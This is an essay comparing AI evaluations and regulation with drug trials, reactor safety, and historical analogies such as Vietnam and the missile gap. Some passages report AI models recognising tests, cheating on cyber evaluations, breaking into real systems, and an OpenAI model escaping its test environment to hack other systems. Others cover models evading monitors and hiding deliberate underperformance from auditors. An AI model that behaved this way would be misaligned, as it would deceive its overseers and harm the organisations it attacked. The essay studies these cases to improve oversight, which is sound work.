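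A drug trial's result can depend on which outcome it measures. In the 1980s many American doctors gave encainide or flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often preceded sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial measured deaths instead of irregular heartbeats. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo, so the drugs had more than doubled the death rate even though they improved patients' heartbeats.

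Nobody can run a trial of reactor meltdowns, so engineers use probabilistic risk assessment. This estimates the chance of a rare accident from the failure rates of parts such as pumps, valves and generators, which fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. They can use a fault tree to work backwards from an accident to its causes. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must all happen to cause the accident, and add the probabilities when any one failure would be enough. Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

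Suppose a reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel. These figures are invented:

- The plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year.
- Each of its two backup generators fails to start 2% of the time.
- Staff fail to restore power before the fuel overheats 10% of the time.

If the generators fail independently, both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The reactor then suffers core damage 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 = 0.000002 times a year, or once in 500,000 years. If there is also a 0.002 chance that a single event, such as a flood, disables both generators at once, the chance of losing both rises to 0.0024, and core damage becomes six times as likely.

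A typical target is at most one case of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, from all causes. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, so that rate would have produced one or two cases. Three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had damaged five reactor cores. The target did not apply to all these plants, but the comparison suggests that such figures can be roughly right but still too optimistic. At Fukushima, a tsunami knocked out backup power at several reactors at once, much like the flood in the example.

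Part of the atomic bomb's danger became obvious in August 1945, when a single bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima and killed at least 70,000 people. Scientists did not publish detailed studies of another part, nuclear winter, until the early 1980s. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war, because its harm may spread unpredictably through connected systems. If so, there may never be a single event that convinces everyone of the danger.

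### What AI evaluations measure

An AI evaluation is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether the model can break into a computer network. Others measure behaviour, such as whether it deceives users when that would help it finish a task. Testers also check whether people can get around the model's safeguards.

| | What people observe | What they compare it with | What a good result can miss |
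|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | Patients' health | A control group | Rare or slow side effects |
| Reactor risk assessment | Failures of parts | A target frequency | Causes nobody listed |
| AI evaluation | Performance on chosen tasks | Earlier models, or a threshold the developer wrote | Hidden abilities, and behaviour that changes outside the test |

Most AI evaluations resemble the heartbeat measurements more than the count of deaths, because they record something that testers hope is connected with harm.

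Passing an evaluation also proves little about rare failures. If a model handles 10,000 test requests without a serious failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model answering 100 million requests a day would fail 30,000 times. This limit also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but users constantly do things that testers did not think of.

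Tests of ability can also underestimate a model, because testers may not get it to do everything it can. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that letting AI agents use more compute during a test changed which tasks they could solve and how fast the technology seemed to be advancing. A test with little compute, like a drug trial at a low dose, may miss effects that appear at higher levels. The institute also found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber abilities, so testers have to check how a model got its score.

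The tests also become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure further progress. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

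### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

An AI model may do something similar without being programmed to, by picking up clues that it is in a test and behaving better than it otherwise would. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its isolated test systems had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it, despite measures to prevent this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A March review by METR (2026) raised the same concern about the company's earlier results.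 Drug regulators have never had this problem, because a molecule cannot change its effects in response to being tested.

The opposite mistake also happens. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. If a model believed the testers, its actions reveal little about what it would do to a target it knew was real, but they would be alarming if it had realised the truth and carried on.

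Such failures are difficult to count even after they happen. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three of the incidents. In August it discovered that the search had missed some records, and it found the fourth incident in them. It then searched roughly 481 million records, chosen more widely, and found nothing else as serious.

### Two results from late 2026

The clearest measurement of a dangerous ability came on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. Nobody had planted a way into the network. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

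In April, Claude Mythos Preview, the best model on AISI's easier test network, had completed the attack in only 3 of 10 attempts. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the speed of progress surprised the institute.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model hacked a network in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute. These results imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on that network. But the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore strong evidence of the model's ability, but much weaker evidence of how often a criminal using the public version would get into a real company's network.

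It is also hard to define the point at which a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI gives its highest cyber rating, "Critical", to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The definition has no number for "many", though a reactor engineer would want one. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

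In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, from February's "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed for METR that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and did not think the company had shown enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied on limited capabilities.

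A small research reactor can be safe for the same kind of reason, because its fuel produces too little heat to melt. That argument doesn't apply to a full-sized power station. Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to, so this reason for confidence in them may not last long.

The review was also fairly limited. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. The FDA, by contrast, can inspect a drug company's records and refuse approval if the evidence is too weak.

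### Does regulation need a disaster first?

If tests cannot show convincingly that AI is dangerous, governments may wait until it has hurt many people. Safety law offers plenty of support for this gloomy view, but there are exceptions:

| Rule | What had happened beforehand |
|---|---|
| First international convention on safety at sea, 1914 | The *Titanic* sank in 1912, killing about 1,500 people |
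| US drug safety law, 1938 | A poisonous medicine killed 105 people |
| US Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people |
| Restrictions on combining DNA, 1975–76 | No known injury |
| Treaty banning blinding laser weapons, 1995 | Armies had developed such weapons but hardly used them |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | No AI catastrophe |

The best documented exception is the DNA case, in which scientists halted some of their own experiments until the Asilomar meeting. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria that live in the human gut. Other scientists objected, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter calling for a halt to two kinds of experiment.

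At Asilomar the following February, scientists agreed on restrictions that matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded. Researchers then tested the danger in a high-security laboratory by giving mice bacteria that carried DNA from a mouse tumour virus. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The agency began to relax its rules in the late 1970s.

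Asilomar therefore shows that people can restrain a technology before it harms anyone, and then use the pause to measure the danger. But that pause was easy to accept because it lasted only about eight months, affected few laboratories and threatened little commercial income. The ban on blinding lasers was also easy to accept, since few armies badly wanted them. Rules seem to pass without a disaster when they impose little burden, while disasters persuade legislators to accept heavier burdens. AI policy fits this pattern so far, since American developers have accepted reporting duties and voluntary reviews, but Congress has given no regulator the power to block a model.

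A disaster can also lead to a poorly targeted rule. After the *Titanic* sank, reformers demanded more lifeboats. In 1915 the *Eastland*, an already unstable Great Lakes steamer, capsized in Chicago soon after its owners added boats and rafts, killing 844 people.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima led to control, although Hiroshima is often the main example of that pattern. Several people who shaped the early nuclear order thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and governments took over a decade to create the first international nuclear authority. She adds that governments adopted the controls they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones.

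Smaller incidents have already had some effect on AI. In September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", where METR's president discussed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents. These slowdowns are closer to Asilomar than to the 1938 drug law, although the companies can end them whenever they like.

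### Borrowing from reactor safety

The best argument for copying reactor engineers is that their calculations can reveal weak points even when the final number is unreliable. In 1975 a government study led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Reviewers complained that the study understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the US regulator withdrew its support for the study's summary. But Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error mattered more than the large pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. Both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, when a valve stuck open, operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the cooling water, and about half the core melted.

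The nuclear industry responded by setting up a body through which power companies inspected one another, since an accident at one plant could close them all. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, thinks AI companies share the same kind of risk and could set up a similar body. However, the power companies formed theirs after an accident, and it was backed by a government regulator that could shut plants down.

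Critics object that nobody can yet calculate an AI failure rate. Engineers have decades of failure records for pumps, but developers replace AI models within months. Thousands of copies of one model share the same flaws, so using one copy to check another may help as little as a backup generator that the same flood would disable. A misaligned model might also try to get past its operator, which a pump does not do.

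Anthropic's risk report shows that such a calculation is still a long way off. It describes severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model as "very unlikely", and mitigation of catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely". If "very unlikely" means 1% to 5% and "somewhat likely" means 55% to 75%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the harm is not mitigated is between 0.25% and 2.25%. The upper figure is nine times the lower one only because the words are imprecise.

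Replacing the words with invented numbers would not help. NASA managers once put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

Reactor regulators have faced both difficulties, though. The United States licensed power reactors for well over a decade before Rasmussen's study. Officials assumed a severe accident would happen and required strong containment buildings and distance from large towns. An AI regulator could likewise require several separate barriers, such as guarded weights, limited permissions and outside monitoring, without knowing how often each would fail.

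To protect against saboteurs, nuclear regulators specify the attackers that a plant must be able to stop, rather than relying on failure rates, and mock attackers test the plant's guards at least once every three years. The equivalent for AI is to assume that a model is trying to evade its monitors and test whether it can. AISI already has a team that attacks the monitors inside frontier AI companies. This approach answers the objection about pumps better than any estimate of how likely a model is to be misaligned, but it works only while the people or models playing the attacker are at least as capable as the model they stand in for.

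### Evidence that would settle the question

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk mainly about verifying companies' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to check. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

A good first step would be for a developer and an outside evaluator to write down, before each release, how often they expect particular failures, such as an agent entering a system without permission, in the first six months. They would then compare these forecasts with records of actual use, including use inside the company. If the forecasts were right within a factor of two or three for several models in a row, a regulator could begin to treat evaluations somewhat like drug trials. If failures were repeatedly ten times as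 common as forecast, or of kinds nobody had listed, passing an evaluation should not be enough to approve a release.

Forecasts cannot test for a catastrophe that has never happened, but researchers can measure how well auditors find hidden problems. One team would secretly train faults into some models but not others, and a second team would try to identify the faulty ones. AISI has run games of this kind to see whether auditors can detect models that deliberately underperform. If auditors caught 18 of 20 faulty models, their estimated miss rate would be 10%, though the true rate could plausibly be as high as 28%. A reactor engineer would find that alarmingly high for a single barrier, but a regulator could use the figure, and the next group of auditors could try to improve on it.

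## Do historical comparisons improve decisions or distort them?

People rely on precedents most when they have little direct evidence, as with an AI catastrophe that has never happened. Some think even an imperfect precedent is better than a guess, while others think a vivid precedent stops people from looking for anything better.

*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives an example for each side. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a small team on a new course for Israeli schools. Team members predicted they would need 18 to 30 months to prepare a proposal. Kahneman then asked an experienced colleague how similar projects had gone. The colleague recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

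In the other example, American officials approved an oil refinery in Maine because a similar site at Milford Haven in Wales seemed safe. They looked at no other site, and Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

Kahneman's colleague could count many similar projects. People who compare AI to the atomic bomb have only one Manhattan Project to draw on, so they are closer to the position of the officials, who also had a single case.

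### Three analogies for Vietnam

On 21 July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers to decide whether to send 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against sending them. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, replied that staying out was more likely to start a world war, and compared Ball's caution to "our own indolence at Munich".

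Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used declassified documents and interviews with officials to study whether such comparisons affected decisions or only helped to justify them. He concluded that officials used analogies to work out what kind of problem they faced, what was at stake, and which options were likely to succeed. Three analogies mattered most:

| Precedent | What had happened | What it implied for Vietnam |
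|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | Britain and France gave in to Hitler, and a world war followed | Resist now or fight a bigger war later |
| Korea, 1950–53 | American-led forces saved South Korea, but China joined the war when they advanced towards its border | Send troops, but do not provoke China |
| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | Vietnamese communists defeated the French army | Stay out or lose as France did |

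The Munich analogy could have justified any use of force, including an invasion of North Vietnam. The Korean War analogy better explains Johnson's choice to send troops and bomb the North but reject heavier attacks that might have brought China into the war.

The officials had heard good reasons to doubt the Korean comparison. In October 1964 Ball listed the differences in a long memorandum. The United Nations had authorised the defence of South Korea, which had a stable government and faced an open invasion by a large army. South Vietnam had no such mandate, its governments kept falling, and its people had been at war for almost twenty years. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) similarly argues that outside communist powers directed the war in Korea, while the war in Vietnam had local roots.

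Khong uses research in psychology to explain why the comparison survived. People tend to choose an analogy for its obvious similarities, then interpret new information to fit it. Woodrow Wilson, for example, worried that a dispute with Britain would lead to war partly because James Madison, the president during the War of 1812, had also gone to Princeton. An official who compared Vietnam to Korea could treat a defeat as a reason to send more troops, since American forces had nearly lost South Korea before they recovered, while someone who compared it to Dien Bien Phu would see the same defeat as a reason to leave.

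Khong convincingly explains why Johnson chose a limited war, but gives weaker support to the idea that analogies caused the mistake. Officials who already wanted to intervene may have preferred the Korean analogy for that reason. Ball also relied on an analogy, and his was the better guide. Comparisons helped President Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when he chose a naval blockade over an air strike partly because he feared stumbling into war as Europe had in 1914.

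### Neustadt and May's remedy

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught Harvard students how to use history in government, proposed a remedy in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. They did not expect officials to stop using analogies, so they suggested some quick checks:

1. Write down what you know about the present situation, what is unclear and what you are presuming.
2. List the likenesses and differences between the present situation and each precedent that comes to mind.
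3. Trace how the present problem arose, instead of starting from the latest crisis.
4. Ask what new evidence would make you change your mind.

The last check comes from an American vaccination campaign. In February 1976 an army recruit in New Jersey died of swine flu, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed more than half a million Americans. A government adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence should make them change their plans, but his colleagues did not pursue the question. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and stopped in December after reports that the vaccine could cause paralysis.

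The first check is useful for the claim that the United States must race China to superintelligence. The quality of Chinese models is well known, the Chinese government's aims are unclear, and the idea that being first would bring a decisive advantage is a presumption. Comparing the situation to the Manhattan Project can make all three seem equally certain.

Neustadt and May supported their method with case studies, which they chose knowing how each had turned out. They did not test whether officials who used it made better decisions.

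### An experiment with forecasts

Green and Armstrong tested a related method in a study published in a journal in 2007. They wrote short, disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They then asked experts to choose what had happened in each from a list of three to six outcomes.

Some experts simply used their judgement. Others listed similar cases, rated each one's similarity to the conflict from 0 to 10, and noted which outcome it matched. The researchers then took the outcome of the most similar case as that expert's forecast. This is how often each method was right:

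| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts with one analogy | 38% |
| Experts with two or more analogies | 56% |
| Two or more analogies, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The structured method did better in seven of the eight conflicts. Following the rule also worked better than letting experts overrule it. In 22 cases, experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, and only 25% of those forecasts were right, whereas the rule would have got 45% right.

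The results partly support using several comparisons, as Klyman and Piliero recommend for AI. But combining the outcomes of all the analogies reduced accuracy to about 40%. So it seems better to think of several precedents and rely on the closest than to average them. For AI, that could mean using one precedent for stolen weights and another for release rules, rather than seeking a compromise between the bomb and electricity.

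The evidence has serious limits. The researchers did not assign experts to methods at random, and experts who could think of two analogies may simply have known more. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts, although Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* presents it as the method's general result. The same article gives 62% for simulated interaction, in which people act out the roles of the two sides, so officials may forecast conflicts just as well without a precedent.

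The eight conflicts were also of familiar kinds, such as a pay dispute, whereas nobody has seen a government deal with superintelligence. The method is probably more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a company will comply with an inspection, because former nuclear inspectors and drug regulators have direct experience with such questions.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether a forecast is right. *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, published by innovations report, describes a related study of unaided experts in which 28% of high-confidence forecasts were correct, compared with 41% of low-confidence ones.

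### What the comparisons do to public opinion

In an experiment published in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave Americans different arguments about an AI arms race with China. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a call to stay ahead of China had little effect. A warning from Elon Musk that the race could cause a catastrophic war reduced support for more military spending on AI by 27%. A similar warning from Stephen Hawking, with an appeal to common humanity, had little effect. The researchers told everyone, including the control group, that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the phrase "arms race" itself.

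Newer research comes closer to answering that question. *AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment with 2,500 Americans, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people heard that other countries were developing them. Support rose whether those countries were rivals or allies, so fear of an enemy may not be the whole explanation. Similarly, in a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons, and 53% supported it if other countries developed them first.

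But in the experiment, hearing about competitors did not reduce support for international limits. In 2025, CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gave people arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, and 74% favoured one, down from 81% the year before. In Change Research's April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Talk of a race therefore seems to make people more willing to build weapons without making them abandon support for rules.

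Warnings of a nuclear-scale danger have a modest effect on how dangerous people think AI is. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and job losses, although critics of such warnings had feared they would.

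Advocates who want people to act on AI risk have had more trouble. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme. They think nuclear warnings worked in 1983, when the film *The Day After* showed an attack on American cities, because many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. People have no comparable memory of an AI disaster.

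A recent incident may be more persuasive than a historical comparison. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that AI company leaders' warnings did not persuade conservatives in the first focus groups. The polling firm told the next groups how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face, and many people were horrified. The firm also changed other parts of its script, so it can't be sure how much of the difference came from the incident.

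None of this research compares the main precedents directly. It also measures public opinion, whereas a few officials made the decisions about Vietnam.

### Does race talk create races?

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that calling AI development a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. A government that believes it is in a race has less time for safety and less reason to talk to its rival. If it speeds up, the rival may see this as proof of hostile intent and speed up too, which starts a real race.

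Later events provide some evidence for the first part of this argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, shortly after the US government published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is one person's account, but it describes the mechanism Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind.

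The best historical test is the "missile gap". In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and American politicians and journalists soon warned that it would have far more of them than the United States. Declassified intelligence estimates show how the expected number fell:

| Date of US estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles expected in mid-1961 or soon after |
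|---|---|
| August 1958 | Up to 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| August 1960 | 50 to 200, depending on the agency |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4, plus a few test launchers |

The United States already had several dozen missiles by the end of 1961, and satellite photographs had shown that it was ahead of the Soviet Union. President Kennedy, who had campaigned in 1960 on a supposed missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour, kept expanding the American force anyway. It reached 1,054 missiles in 1967, and the Soviet Union overtook it around 1970. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so many missiles if it had known more about Soviet plans.

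This supports the claim that talk can enlarge an arms race, though talk did not create the rivalry. The Soviet Union was building missiles, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned them out like sausages. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union also had its own reasons to build more.

The evidence from newspapers is similarly mixed. *Understanding the power narratives have over different approaches to transformational technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, found that the *New York Times* supported international control of the bomb in 1946 but published calls for American superiority by 1947. The change came before the first Soviet bomb test, so fear of a rival's arsenal did not cause it. But it came after the Soviet Union blocked the Baruch Plan, so the newspaper may have been reacting to events rather than causing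 them.

People who defend calling AI competition a race reply that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. In 2017 the Chinese government announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, and both countries want the military benefits. This is good evidence that they compete, but it doesn't settle what they are competing over. Transformer notes that China's main AI plan concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and never mentions superintelligence. Hatz found that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, although military AI could produce one.

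If China mainly wants to use AI in factories and hospitals, an American crash programme to build superintelligence could start a contest with China that was not already under way.

### Who gains from each comparison

| Comparison | Who may gain | What they may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | AI developers, defence agencies and contractors | Larger budgets, contracts and lighter regulation |
| Nuclear-scale danger | Safety groups and arms control experts | Attention, funding and influence |
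| Medicines | Regulators and large developers | New powers, or rules that small competitors cannot afford |
| Encryption or electricity | Chipmakers and open-weight developers | Freedom to sell chips and publish models |

Much of the evidence concerns comparisons to an arms race. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The Defense Department's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while contractors that warned about China won large contracts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies in both countries also cite the race as a reason to avoid regulation.

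Critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation that pays for work on catastrophic AI risk and has close links with Anthropic. The organisations that tested messages about AI danger want the public to demand regulation.

If someone stands to gain from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it does not make the claim false. In the August 1960 estimates of Soviet missiles, the US Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest figure, 200. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest, 50. Each service's estimate suited its budget, and even the lower figure was more than ten times the true number. Satellite photographs settled the question, which could not have been settled by knowing who would profit.

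### How to find out

Researchers could repeat Green and Armstrong's experiment with AI policy questions that will have clear answers within a year, such as whether a government will refuse an export licence. They would randomly assign officials to use no precedent, one vivid precedent, several structured ones, or role play. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement as large as the original, from 32% to 46%, they would need about 190 independent forecasts in each group, spread over far more than eight questions. If one vivid precedent produced worse forecasts than none, the critics would be right about the way most people now use history.

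Testing the claim about race talk requires evidence from governments. Historians will eventually be able to read what Chinese officials wrote after American leaders declared a race, as Khong read Johnson's files. Until then, researchers could compare the dates of major American speeches and model releases with changes in Chinese spending and safety rules. If China responds to new models but not to speeches, changing the language will do little to slow the race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning deserves much more weight if China responds to speeches even when no important model has appeared.
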